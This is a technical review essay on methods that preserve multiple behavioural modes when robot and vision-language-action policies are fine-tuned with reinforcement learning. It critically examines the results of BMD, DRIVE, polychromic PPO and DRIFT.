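The clearest success and the clearest failure were both on Lift. The residual policy always grasped the peg at the same end until BMD was added, after which it used both ends equally often and still succeeded 99% of the time. DPPO kept a single grasp with or without BMD, although Longhini and colleagues write that BMD lets the policy retain both. The fresh noise in DPPO's sampler may have weakened the steering policy's control, but that can't be the whole explanation, because DPPO uses the same sampler on Avoid, where BMD did help.

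On Avoid, policies fine-tuned with BMD kept 7 to 10 of the 20 routes the pretrained policy covered. The loss looks smaller when measured by entropy. These policies used the equivalent of 5 to 6.5 equally common routes, compared with about 7 before fine-tuning and 1 or 1.5 after fine-tuning without BMD, so most of the lost routes were probably ones the pretrained policy seldom took.

Longhini and colleagues again attribute the remaining collapse to the routes' unequal rewards. The number of codes may also have contributed. If 16 codes each settled on one of the 20 routes at random, they would cover about 11 routes on average, because some codes would share a route. Steering with BMD apparently kept ten routes in every run, which suggests a systematic cause rather than chance. Repeating the experiment with 32 or 64 codes would show whether that cause was having too few codes.

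For ANYmal, the paper says that BMD preserved all four goals, but one of the three runs lost a goal. The residual policy without BMD did at least as well, covering 3.67 goals with 98% success. BMD fixed a weakness of steering in this task, but an engineer could have avoided that weakness by using the residual policy instead.

Kitchen had the largest drop in success. Steering with BMD kept most of the pretrained policy's variety. The steered policy learned to extend each of the pretrained policy's three pairs of chores with a third chore, though some runs lost the sequence of microwave, burner and light. The other 21 sequences never appeared. Without BMD, the methods all settled on the same sequence. According to Longhini and colleagues, overall success fell because some sequences are less reliable than others.

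### When the goals moved

In the plane task, the goals were moved away from the demonstrated positions before fine-tuning, so the policy had to learn new movements as well as keep its modes.

| Method | Goals covered, 22.5° | Mode entropy, 22.5° | Goals covered, 45° | Mode entropy, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 4 → 4 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 2 → 4 | 0.59 → 0.94 |
| Steering | 1 → 1.33 | 0.00 → 0.46 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.00 → 0.84 |
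| DPPO | 2.33 → 4 | 0.40 → 0.99 | 1.67 → 3 | 0.02 → 0.74 |

With BMD, the residual policy and DPPO both improved and succeeded in every episode, but steering did not. After the smaller rotation, steering without BMD had always reached one goal, and adding BMD cut its average success from 100% to 33%. The spread between runs is consistent with one run reaching all four goals and two never reaching any.

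Longhini and colleagues describe this as BMD reducing the collapse without preventing it, but that description omits that two of the three runs apparently stopped working. They do conclude that steering alone is not enough here and that the original policy needs further training.

After the larger rotation, steering succeeded in about a third of episodes both with and without BMD. But the published figures for the BMD version can't all be correct. A success rate of 33% and a mode-averaged success of 8% can both be right only if every episode headed for the same goal, whereas an entropy of 0.84 means the episodes were spread widely. Even if the entropy is right, it isn't evidence of useful variety, because most attempts failed.

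### Does the staging matter?

These experiments compare the whole method with no method. To find out which parts were responsible for the differences, Longhini and colleagues removed them one at a time from the residual policy on Lift.

| Version | Mode-averaged success | Modes covered | Mode entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No BMD | 0.50 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Full BMD | 0.99 | 2 | 1.00 |
| No discovery stage | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.74 |
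| No growing episodes | 0.83 | 1.33 | 0.95 |
| Inference model and steering policy frozen after discovery | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

The paper's text most likely swaps the labels of two of these versions, and the table above follows that reading. The text uses "NO-PRE" for the version with the frozen networks and "NO-FT" for the one that concerns the discovery stage, but the labels presumably stand for "no pretraining" and "no fine-tuning". The text also describes freezing the networks as catastrophic, and the row with zero success is labelled "NO-FT". That row could in principle describe a policy trained only on the intrinsic reward, but such a policy should have used both grasps, and the row's entropy is zero.

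On this reading, the codes and the intrinsic reward raised mode-averaged success from 0.50 to 0.79 without a separate discovery stage, and adding that stage raised it to 0.99. The codes and the intrinsic reward therefore account for more than half of the total gain.

The growing episode length is part of the discovery stage, so the version without that stage presumably lacked it too. If so, adding a discovery stage with full-length episodes raised mode-averaged success only from 0.79 to 0.83, though it made the two grasps much more balanced. Most of the benefit of staging would then depend on starting with short episodes.

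Three runs per version are too few to be confident about these differences. Across three runs, the version without a discovery stage covered four of six possible modes, and full BMD covered all six. A t-test on mode-averaged success gives a p-value of about 0.1 for both the discovery stage and the growing episodes. If either part made no real difference, a gap this large would still appear in about one comparison in ten.

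Staging should also matter less on Lift than on Avoid. The reason for adding the task reward late is that the policy could otherwise converge on a shorter route before the codes have separated. The routes in Avoid differ in length, but neither end of the peg in Lift offers an obvious advantage of that kind. An ablation on Avoid would test this argument more directly, ideally with steering or DPPO as well as the residual policy.

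The failure of the frozen version is easier to interpret, because a drop from 0.99 to 0 is far larger than the variation between runs. Longhini and colleagues explain that fine-tuning leads the robot into states that the inference model has never seen, so its guesses are no longer informative. Uninformative guesses can't fully explain the failure, since the residual policy masters Lift with no intrinsic reward. The outdated reward probably drew the policy away from the task. For example, if the frozen model gives a high-confidence guess in some unfamiliar state, the robot can collect intrinsic reward there without lifting the peg.

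The result fits the earlier advice to update the inference model slowly rather than freeze it. But the ablation also froze the steering policy, so it doesn't show which of the two networks needed to keep learning.

### Choosing λ and the number of codes

A larger λ, the weight of the intrinsic reward, lowered the residual policy's success rate on Lift, as the worked example with two routes would suggest. Longhini and colleagues list the need to tune λ carefully as a limitation of the method. Their plot for this test shows only success rates, so it helps set an upper limit on λ but doesn't show how small λ can be before modes start to disappear.

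They tested the number of codes on the plane with the goals rotated by 45°.

| Codes | Residual: success, goals covered | DPPO: success, goals covered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100%, 3 | 100%, 3 |
| 8 | 100%, 4 | 64%, 2.33 |
| 16 | 100%, 4 | 79%, 2 |

With four codes for four goals, both methods missed a goal. Their entropy of 0.74 almost exactly matches the value expected when two codes lead to the same goal and the other two each lead to a goal of their own. As with DIAYN, the inference model could apparently distinguish the two codes that shared a goal by slight differences in their paths, and here the policy lost a mode as a result.

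Extra codes solved the problem for the residual policy but not for DPPO. With eight codes, DPPO's results are consistent with two runs that succeeded about 96% of the time and one that always failed. With 16 codes, it still headed for all four goals but reached only two reliably. Longhini and colleagues conclude that having too many codes is not critical in practice, but their results support this only for the residual policy.

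The main results for this rotation match those for the residual policy with 16 codes and DPPO with four, the best setting for each. Methods without BMD don't have a number of codes to choose, so the comparison slightly favours BMD. A user who doesn't know how many modes to expect also has to try several values. Judging which value worked best requires counting modes, and that needs mode labels, which BMD doesn't use in training.

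### Running the policy without steering

After fine-tuning on Lift, Longhini and colleagues removed the steering policy and drew ordinary Gaussian noise instead. The residual version still covered both grasps, though its mode-averaged success fell from 0.99 to 0.94 and its entropy from 1.00 to 0.93.

Under ordinary noise, the pretrained policy reached for each end of the peg about equally often, but it usually failed to lift the peg. BMD kept both grasps in use during training, and the residual network apparently learned to correct both. Afterwards, the frozen policy could select an end on its own, and the corrections made either grasp work.

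This is useful for anyone who wants a more reliable policy without managing codes. However, the evidence comes from one method on one task. Removing the steering policy also barely changed DPPO's results, but DPPO had only one grasp left to preserve. On Avoid, where the pretrained policy used its routes unevenly, ordinary noise might rarely select some of the routes that BMD had kept.

### Different runs, different codes

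For ANYmal, Longhini and colleagues compared the three trained steering policies over 1,024 episodes each, using the same sequence of codes. With the first two policies, each code led to a different goal. With the third, two codes led to the same goal and one goal was missing. Success rates on the goals each policy kept ranged from 89% to 100%.

The meaning of the codes changed from run to run. No code led to the same goal in the first two runs, although both found the same four goals. This is expected, because nothing in training ties a particular code to a particular goal. To send the robot to a specific goal, a user has to try each code after training and note where it leads, and do so again after any retraining.

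### Noisy sensors and a locked joint

Two tests under harder conditions also used ANYmal. One added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the robot's observations, and the other disabled the first joint of one leg.

| Condition | Version | Success | Goals covered | Mode entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Pretrained | 32% | 0 | 0.99 |
| Noisy sensors | Steering | 100% | 1 | 0.00 |
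| Noisy sensors | Steering with BMD | 96% | 4 | 0.99 |
| Locked joint | Pretrained | 5% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Locked joint | Steering | 98% | 1 | 0.00 |
| Locked joint | Steering with BMD | 69% | 2 | 0.99 |

Sensor noise made little difference to BMD. With the locked joint, average success was 29 percentage points lower with BMD than without it. The robot reached the four goals in 98%, 92%, 79% and 2% of attempts, and the third narrowly missed the threshold for coverage.

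The average success rate understates how well BMD would work for a user who can choose the code, because drawing codes at random sends about a quarter of the episodes towards a goal that the robot almost never reaches. Always using the code for the best goal would give 98% success, the same as steering without BMD, and the codes for two other goals would still succeed most of the time. The intrinsic reward does not remove modes that no longer work, so someone has to test the codes and exclude the bad ones.

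Both steering policies trained under the same disturbance they later faced, so the tests don't show whether a robot that keeps several modes copes better with an unexpected fault, which is the main practical reason for keeping them. Kumar and colleagues tested this directly by adding obstacles and weakening motors after training. A similar test for BMD would block the most common route in Avoid and count how many of the remaining codes still get through. Longhini and colleagues also avoided more severe faults. Disabling the second joint made the pretrained robot fall immediately, leaving no modes to discover.

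### Larger models and later work

All of these experiments ran in simulation, with small networks that received exact positions rather than camera images. Longhini and colleagues designed BMD to find modes within one task, and they expect that large datasets with many tasks would need a richer set of codes, perhaps arranged in a hierarchy.

For large robot models, the more immediate obstacle may be that their actions hardly depend on the noise. Gökmen and colleagues found this with π₀.₅ in their LIBERO experiments, where two existing methods that steer through the noise raised success on the 62 hard tasks from 5.3% to only 7.2% and 7.3%. Those methods aim at a specified target, whereas BMD aims at a set of distinct behaviours. But BMD also needs the noise to affect the actions, so it would probably struggle with this model too.

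The choice of checkpoint can make this worse. *AWLS* (2026), which steers policies that generate an action in a single step, reports that a policy can lose its sensitivity to noise late in imitation training, after its task performance has stopped improving. The last checkpoint may therefore be a poor one to freeze. Without running the robot, the method scores each saved checkpoint on how close the best action from several noise samples comes to a held-out demonstration, and on how far the action moves when the noise changes slightly. The same checks would be a sensible precaution before BMD, although a strong response to noise doesn't guarantee several modes.

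As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated BMD's results. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* offers another way to preserve variety, but its evaluation measures the entropy of actions rather than the number of successful routes, so its results can't be compared directly with BMD's mode counts.

*Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies* (Yu, Sanokowski and Khadiv, 2026) cites BMD as an example of the extra rewards that reinforcement learning needs to find diverse solutions. Its own method instead repeats three steps.

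1. A modified sampler steers the diffusion policy towards actions that it rarely produces but that are not far outside its normal range.
2. An optimiser tries many small variations of the resulting trajectory in simulation and repairs it until it completes the task.
3. The program adds the successful trajectories to the demonstrations and trains the policy on them.

In tests by Yu and colleagues, 59% of the sampler's action chunks fell in the intended range, compared with 5% for ordinary sampling. Their method also recovered the left turn in a task where left and right turns were equally good but the starting policy had been trained only on right turns. BMD would have been little help there, because it relies on modes that the pretrained policy already produces. In Kitchen, Yu and colleagues' method found unusual orders of chores, including some with at least four chores completed. The method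 needs a simulator accurate enough for the optimiser to repair each trajectory, and it retrains the policy after every round.

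## Rewarding different ways to succeed: DRIVE on vision-language-action models

π₀ and π₀.₅ are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put zucchini on plate", into robot actions. They generate action chunks by flow matching, so, like smaller policies, they can have several behavioural modes. In *Many Ways to Succeed*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how reward fine-tuning changes the variety of these models' behaviour. They then proposed DRIVE (diversity-driven RL fine-tuning for VLA generalisation), which adds a reward bonus for unusual successes.

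Li and colleagues used PPO to fine-tune both models, which had already been trained to imitate demonstrations. They used a technique from *π_RL* (2025) that adds noise to each flow-matching step so that the step has a probability PPO can use, much as in DPPO.

In ManiSkill3, a simulator in which an arm puts objects on a plate, fine-tuning raised success from 41% to 75% for π₀ and from 52% to 77% for π₀.₅. Li and colleagues found that rollouts from the same starting situation became more alike during training, but that the successful ones became more different from each other.

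Both trends can occur together because failures become rarer. Suppose two successes have a similarity of 0.8, two failures 0.6, and a success and a failure 0.4. At a success rate of 41%, the average similarity over all pairs is 0.54. At 75%, it rises to 0.58 even if the similarity between successes drops to 0.7, because fewer pairs combine a success with a failure.

Rising similarity among all rollouts is therefore weak evidence that a policy has lost solutions. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) saw such a rise while fine-tuning another VLA model, OpenVLA-OFT, and called it action mode collapse. They did not analyse successful rollouts separately, so the shrinking share of failures may explain part of the rise.

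### Measuring the similarity of two trajectories

Li and colleagues compare trajectories with the global alignment kernel (GAK), which works as follows.

1. Each time the model plans a chunk, the program averages the model's internal representation of the images and instruction into one vector. It adds another vector for the final scene.
2. The local similarity k of two vectors is (cos θ + 1)/2, where θ is the angle between them. It is 1 if they point in the same direction.
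3. The program considers every way of matching the two sequences in order, including ways that pause one sequence while the other advances. For each alignment, it multiplies the local similarities along the way, and then it adds up the products.
4. It divides the total by √(K(x, x) K(y, y)), where K(x, x) is the total for a trajectory compared with itself. Identical trajectories therefore score 1.

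Step 3 doesn't require listing the alignments. If G(a, b) is the total for the first a vectors of one trajectory and the first b of the other, then

G(a, b) = k(a, b) × [G(a − 1, b) + G(a, b − 1) + G(a − 1, b − 1)].

Suppose a run passes through three scenes: the start, the left side of a bar and the goal. Suppose also that any two different scenes have a local similarity of 0.5. A run that passes the bar on the right has a similarity of 0.58 with the first run. A run that passes on the left but stays beside the bar for one extra chunk has a similarity of 0.77 with the first run.

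The kernel thus tolerates a short pause, but large differences in length make the score much lower. The ManiSkill3 robot carries out five actions per chunk, so a run of 20 actions has four chunks and a run of 40 has eight. The similarity between these two runs is only 0.40, even if every scene looks identical to the model. *Emotional Expression Classification using Time-Series Kernels* (2013) cites an argument by the kernel's developer, Marco Cuturi, that when sequences have similar lengths, the kernel avoids rating each one as similar only to itself.

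Variation in episode length may explain part of the trend for π₀, because the standard deviation of its successful episodes' lengths rose from 10.0 actions under the imitation policy to 14.5 after fine-tuning. For π₀.₅ it fell from 11.7 to 10.5, so length variation is an unlikely explanation there.

### Pass@K and Coverage@K

Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K attempts from the same start succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, it equals

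1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If fine-tuning raises p, the chance of success on each attempt, from 10% to 60%, Pass@4 rises from 34% to 97%, but Pass@64 is above 99% in both cases. Li and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran π₀ up to 256 times from each of 32 starts. The fine-tuned policy did much better than the imitation policy with a few attempts, but the gap narrowed with more. From many of the starts, the imitation policy could already succeed, but only on a small share of its attempts.

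In language models, by contrast, reward training can raise Pass@1 but lower Pass@K for large K, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*.

A robot that always takes the same successful route has a perfect Pass@K, so Li and colleagues also measure Coverage@K. Their reference set contains every success from the imitation policy's 256 rollouts at a given start. For each reference success, they find the most similar success among K rollouts of the policy under test, never matching a trajectory with itself. Coverage@K is the average of these similarities.

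With four rollouts, the fine-tuned policy covered 73.1%, about as much as the imitation policy covered with eight. With 32 or more rollouts, the imitation policy covered more.

### Comparing equal numbers of successes

A policy that succeeds more often has more trajectories to match with the reference set, so its Coverage@K can rise without any change in the variety of its successes. Having more successes doesn't automatically lower their average similarity, but it can change which starts count towards that average. With eight rollouts, a start with a 5% success rate has a 6% chance of producing at least two successes, while a start with a 50% success rate has a 96% chance. Fine-tuning could therefore add difficult starts to the average whose solutions happen to vary more.

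In their appendix, Li and colleagues removed the difference in numbers by sampling 64 successes from each version of π₀ at every start.

| Measure | Imitation policy | Fine-tuned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the reference set | 95.2% | 90.9% |
| Vendi score | 3.13 | 3.36 |
| Attempts needed for 64 successes | 258 | 123 |

The Vendi score is the effective number of different trajectories, calculated from their pairwise similarities. It is 1 if all 64 trajectories are identical and 64 if they have nothing in common. The difference of 0.23 is within the margin of error, since its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

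Most of the fine-tuned policy's advantage thus came from succeeding more often. There is no clear evidence that its successes were more varied when equal numbers were compared. Li and colleagues did not run this comparison for π₀.₅, so the rise in variety there could still reflect more than a higher number of successes.

The lower coverage isn't clear evidence of a loss either, because the reference set came from the imitation policy, which gives that policy an advantage. Coverage can also stay high when a mode is missing. Suppose 90% of the reference trajectories pass a bar on the left and 10% on the right, and the fine-tuned policy always goes left. If trajectories on the same side match perfectly and those on opposite sides have a similarity of 0.58, coverage is still 96%.

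### Why other studies can still find collapse

Longhini and colleagues assign each trajectory to a mode and count the modes, whereas GAK measures any difference between trajectories. If an arm always passes the bar on the left but starts taking a wider range of paths, GAK similarity falls while the number of modes stays at one. Li and colleagues did not count modes, so the successful trajectories in their experiments could have become more varied within each mode while some modes disappeared.

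The policies may also have been at an earlier stage of collapse. In the three-outcome example, the rarer success declined mostly after the success rate had passed 98%. Li and colleagues' policies still failed in about a quarter of attempts, while most of the collapsed policies in Longhini and colleagues' experiments succeeded at least 98% of the time.

Differences in route length, the suspected cause of the collapse in Avoid, should also have little effect here. Li and colleagues' formula applies the 0.99 discount once per chunk, so a success that takes two extra chunks is worth only 2% less.

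Results from other fields are mixed too. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on image generators that shares several authors with the DRIVE study, describes diversity collapse as a fundamental limitation of reward fine-tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the reward stage slightly increased variety on most tasks in a language model, recovering about 5% of what training had removed.

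### How DRIVE assigns its bonus

Even if fine-tuning keeps several solutions, an ordinary success reward gives the policy no reason to do so. DRIVE adds one in these steps.

1. The robot makes eight attempts from each of 64 starting situations.
2. For each attempt, the program averages the GAK similarity to the other seven, including failures, and subtracts the result from 1. This gives a difference score d.
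3. It rescales the scores of the successes in each group so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Failures get 0.
4. In its last chunk, each successful attempt earns a bonus of α times its rescaled score, in addition to the task reward. The weight α is between 0.02 and 0.1, depending on the task.
5. PPO updates the model with the combined reward.

Suppose four runs succeed on the left, one succeeds on the right and three fail. The similarity is 0.9 between two left-hand runs, 0.6 between a left-hand and a right-hand run, and 0.5 between a success and a failure. The average similarity to the other seven runs is then 0.69 for each left-hand run and 0.56 for the right-hand run. With α = 0.1, and ignoring the discount, the right-hand run gets a reward of 1.1 and each left-hand run gets 1.

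DRIVE therefore favours rare successes, as inverse probability scaling does, but it doesn't need mode labels. Like SMERL, it gives no bonus to poor attempts. It can't bring back a route that is missing from the group.

When only two attempts succeed, their similarity to each other doesn't distinguish them, so the one that looks less like the failures gets the whole bonus. If all eight succeed and four take each of two routes, small differences within each route determine which attempts get it. The program sets a minimum range for the rescaling so that negligible differences can't earn the full bonus.

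At these weights, the bonus is also too small to protect a much longer route. In the earlier example, the short route returned 0.366 and the long one 0.271. With α = 0.1, the discounted bonus for the long route is at most 0.027. Making the two returns equal would require α = 0.35.

### Does the bonus leave the best policy unchanged?

Li and colleagues state a theorem that DRIVE does not change which policies are optimal. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), an earlier paper on language models, makes a similar claim for its own diversity bonus. Both claims rely on potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell set out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999).

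A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and a step from s to s′ earns an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over an episode of L steps, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

γᴸΦ(s_L) − Φ(s₀).

The robot can't influence Φ(s₀), the potential at the start, but its actions help determine the final state s_L, so the term containing Φ(s_L) can change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which one final state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, they are worth 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.10.

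Grześ shows that setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops solves the problem. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) applies the same correction to exploration bonuses. DRIVE can't use this correction because its potential starts at zero and the final term is the entire bonus. Setting that term to zero would make the theorem hold but remove the bonus.

The proof doesn't account for this because it treats the final state like any other. Its equations require the value of every state to shift by −αΦ(s), but the final state's value stays at zero because no rewards follow it. The potential also depends on the other rollouts in the group, which change as the policy learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the classical guarantee as covering a potential that doesn't change over time.

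The bonus can change which route is best. Suppose the common route always succeeds and an unusual one succeeds 95% of the time. Without the bonus, the common route is better. With α = 0.1 and no discount, the unusual route's expected reward can be 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, compared with 1 for the common route.

The possible harm is small. If a success earns 1, the bonus is at most α, so the best policy under DRIVE's reward succeeds at most 10 percentage points less often than the true optimum, again ignoring the discount. A valid shaping reward would also be less useful for keeping modes. From a given start, it would add the same amount to every policy's return, so a policy with one route would score as well as an equally successful policy with two.

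### Results under changed conditions

To test whether DRIVE made the models more robust, Li and colleagues fine-tuned them under one set of conditions, then evaluated them under both the same conditions and changed ones, such as new camera angles, lighting or instructions. They used LIBERO-Plus, which has four groups of household tasks, and two RoboTwin 2.0 tasks for a two-armed robot. They also ran tests in ManiSkill3 that followed *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) and included unfamiliar objects and objects that move during the attempt.

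For π₀, these were the success rates under changed conditions.

| Benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning | DRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | 46.6% | 48.6% |
| ManiSkill3 | 35.5% | 40.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 62.1% | 71.4% |
| Average | 48.1% | 53.4% |

More than half of the gain in the average came from the two RoboTwin tasks.

For π₀.₅, Li and colleagues also tried three standard ways of keeping a policy varied or close to its starting point. The table gives averages over the same three benchmarks.

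| Method | Change to training | Training conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | No reward fine-tuning | 66.6% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Task reward only | 85.9% | 71.1% |
| Higher noise | More noise while sampling actions | 85.2% | 70.1% |
| Clip-Higher | PPO's upper clip raised from 1.20 to 1.28 | 85.3% | 72.6% |
| KL penalty | β = 0.5, relative to the imitation policy | 87.1% | 71.4% |
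| DRIVE | Bonus for unusual successes | 88.2% | 73.1% |

Clip-Higher lets the probability of a good action rise further in each update, which especially helps rare actions. It came within half a point of DRIVE under changed conditions and scored highest on ManiSkill3.

Each result comes from a single training run, and the published error margins cover only variation between evaluations, so the half-point lead over Clip-Higher could easily be luck. Li and colleagues also set DRIVE's weight separately for each benchmark but used one setting for each alternative method.

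The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is more convincing. Across both models, DRIVE did better in 11 of 12 comparisons under changed conditions. If DRIVE made no difference, the chance of it doing better in at least 11 would be about 0.3%.

### Did variety cause the improvement?

Late in training on ManiSkill3, π₀.₅'s successful rollouts were less alike with DRIVE than without it, which is unsurprising because DRIVE rewards low GAK similarity. Plots of the hand's path are a more independent check. They show 16 rollouts from the same start for each of four tasks, and in several of them DRIVE's successful paths were more spread out.

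The robot could also earn the bonus by taking longer than necessary, because GAK is sensitive to episode length. Li and colleagues report that successful episodes were on average within 0.6% of their length under ordinary fine-tuning. But under the training conditions, DRIVE made π₀'s successful episodes 11% longer on ManiSkill3 and 11% shorter on RoboTwin.

Three control experiments with π₀.₅ on ManiSkill3 changed the bonus itself.

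- **Constant bonus:** every success earned the same extra reward.
- **Shuffled bonus:** the program calculated the usual bonuses but distributed them at random among the successes in each group.
- **No success condition:** unusual failures could earn the bonus too.

DRIVE did better overall than all three. The constant bonus is the weakest control, because adding 0.1 to every success reward of 1 only multiplies it by 1.1. Shuffling is more informative because it keeps the size and spread of the bonuses but breaks their link to behaviour. Its poorer results suggest that rewarding the unusual successes matters.

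How variety helped is less clear. Li and colleagues suggest that a policy with several solutions has alternatives when conditions change. But new lighting doesn't block a route, and each test allowed only one attempt, so the robot couldn't try a second solution after the first failed.

DRIVE may instead have helped by exposing the model to more varied situations during training. Kong and colleagues found evidence that such variety helps. When they trained OpenVLA-OFT on the 512 most varied of 1,024 rollouts, it did as well as when trained on all 1,024, and much better than when trained on 512 ordinary ones.

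### Tests on a real robot

Li and colleagues also trained policies on a simulated copy of a real two-armed robot, then ran them on the robot itself. The robot had to press a bell or a stapler and made 50 attempts per condition.

| Condition | Bell, ordinary → DRIVE | Stapler, ordinary → DRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% → 84% | 76% → 80% |
| Extra objects | 60% → 76% | 64% → 74% |
| New table surface | 68% → 76% | 68% → 82% |
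| New lighting | 64% → 66% | 60% → 76% |

Across the three changed conditions, average success rose from 64% to 75%. With 300 attempts per method, chance variation between attempts is unlikely to explain the gap (p ≈ 0.003). This calculation doesn't account for variation between training runs. Repeating the training with several seeds would show how much of the 11-point gain is due to DRIVE.

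## Rewarding sets of attempts instead of single attempts

DRIVE gives a bonus to each attempt that succeeds in an unusual way. Another approach gives a single score to a whole set of attempts. The score rises with both success and variety, so a set that repeats one good answer doesn't get the maximum.

Suppose a robot has two routes that always succeed and takes route A with probability p and route B otherwise. The ordinary expected reward is 1 for any p, so it gives no reason to keep both routes. Now suppose the program scores attempts in pairs and pays 1 for each different successful route in a pair. Two attempts on the same route earn 1 and two on different routes earn 2, so the expected score is

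1 + 2p(1 − p).

This is 1 if the robot always takes A, 1.18 if it takes A 90% of the time, and reaches its only maximum, 1.5, if the robot uses both equally.

The score also keeps a longer route in use. With the earlier returns of 0.366 for the short route and 0.271 for the long one, if each route's return counts only once per pair of attempts, the policy scores highest by taking the short route 57% of the time. Inverse probability scaling gives the same split. With sets of four attempts, the best share for the short route falls to 53%.

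However, small sets give only a weak incentive to keep many modes. Four attempts drawn uniformly at random from 24 routes cover 3.76 different routes on average, and dropping half the routes lowers this only to 3.53.

### Multiplying reward by variety

Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, score a set of n attempts by

average return × d,

where d measures how varied the set is. Both factors lie between 0 and 1, so a set scores well only if it has some of each. In their grid-world tests, two attempts differ if they visit different sets of rooms. The value of d is the share of different attempts in the set, or 0 if all of them are alike.

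Suppose routes A and B succeed, C fails, and each passes through different rooms.

| Set | Average return | d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, A, A, B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| A, A, B, C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| A, C, C, C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.13 |

The set with one failure scores higher than the set with four successes. Hamid and colleagues intend this because every attempt in a set gets the same credit, so a promising approach can gain probability before it works.

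The drawback is that the policy with the highest expected score sometimes fails even when it could always succeed. If each attempt is a single choice among A, B and C, the best policy fails about 10% of the time. If A is the only way to succeed and C the only way to fail, the expected score is ½(p − p⁴), where p is the probability of A. This is highest at p = 0.63, so the best policy fails 37% of the time. Hamid and colleagues prove that their objective lowers a successful action's probability once it is high enough. This prevents collapse, but it also happens when no other action succeeds. In practice, the effect should be smaller, because their algorithm uses the set score at only some of the states.

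### Sampling sets from intermediate states

The algorithm, polychromic PPO, changes how PPO collects data and calculates advantages.

1. The policy runs eight times from the start.
2. The program picks two states on each run, a third and two-thirds of the way through.
3. It resets the simulator to each of these states and runs the policy eight more times from there. An update therefore uses 8 + 8 × 2 × 8 = 136 trajectories.
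4. At each of the chosen states, it forms four sets of four trajectories and scores them.
5. It subtracts the average of the four scores from each set's score. The result is the advantage for every trajectory in the set, at the chosen state and for the next five steps.
6. At all other states, it uses ordinary PPO advantages.

Without the five extra steps in the grid worlds, ordinary PPO could lead the agent straight back to its usual route. The algorithm also has a KL penalty, but it's measured against the policy that collected the latest data, so it doesn't keep the agent close to the pretrained policy.

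### Success, coverage and new starting points

The main tests used BabyAI and MiniGrid, in which an agent moves through rooms on a grid. The tasks range from walking to an object to following a chain of instructions. Hamid and colleagues pretrained policies on expert demonstrations, then fine-tuned them on 50 fixed combinations of layout and instruction. They later moved the agent to random positions in rooms that the pretrained policy could reach.

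The table gives the success rate from the usual start, followed by the rate from the changed starts.

| Task | Pretrained | REINFORCE | PPO | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34%, 30% | 73%, 41% | 46%, 21% | 80%, 61% |
| Pickup | 21%, 15% | 40%, 22% | 33%, 13% | 63%, 33% |
| Synthseq | 20%, 20% | 45%, 19% | 32%, 17% | 47%, 31% |
| Bosslevel | 21%, 24% | 33%, 23% | 39%, 27% | 45%, 34% |
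| Four Rooms | 70%, 65% | 90%, 83% | 89%, 15% | 92%, 89% |

Polychromic PPO did best in every row. REINFORCE with a bonus for rarely tried actions did slightly better than plain REINFORCE on Synthseq and Four Rooms from the usual start, but not from the changed starts. On Four Rooms from the changed starts, PPO succeeded far less often than the pretrained policy, which shows that fine-tuning can destroy much of what a policy could already do.

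Branching may explain part of polychromic PPO's advantage. Most of its training runs begin partway through a task, which is also useful training for unfamiliar starting points. Running ordinary PPO on the same branching data would separate this effect from the effect of the set score.

Hamid and colleagues also measured Pass@K, here the share of the 50 combinations that a policy solved at least once in K attempts. With enough attempts, REINFORCE and PPO solved fewer combinations than the pretrained policy, while polychromic PPO matched or beat the pretrained policy at almost every number of attempts. Pass@K doesn't measure how many routes a policy uses, so this is only indirect evidence of several routes.

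The task reward itself had to penalise longer routes less than the benchmark's default does. A success at step t earns 1 − 0.5t/100 instead of the default 1 − 0.9t/100, so a 60-step route earns 18% less than a 30-step one, rather than 37% less. Hamid and colleagues report that the change improved diversity, especially for REINFORCE.

Another test measured variety directly by having a sequence model name triangles in a graph that was not in its input, using what it had learned in training. PPO made more of the model's answers valid but reduced the number of different triangles it named. Polychromic PPO gave slightly fewer valid answers than PPO but more different triangles than either PPO or the pretrained model, including more that were absent from the pretraining data.

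### DRIFT: varied images

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* applies a related idea to image generators. Its method, DRIFT, gives each image its own bonus, which depends on the other images in its group. Liu and colleagues use DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity, to turn each image into a vector. An image's bonus is its average squared distance from the others, capped so that strange outliers don't receive too much. DRIFT calculates separate GRPO advantages for the task reward and the bonus, then adds them with a weight λ.

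DRIFT also adds noise to the prompt's internal representation during training. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on the half whose rewards are closest together, which excludes images with extreme rewards. Although the selected images have similar rewards, training on them made the model's output more varied than training on all the images did.

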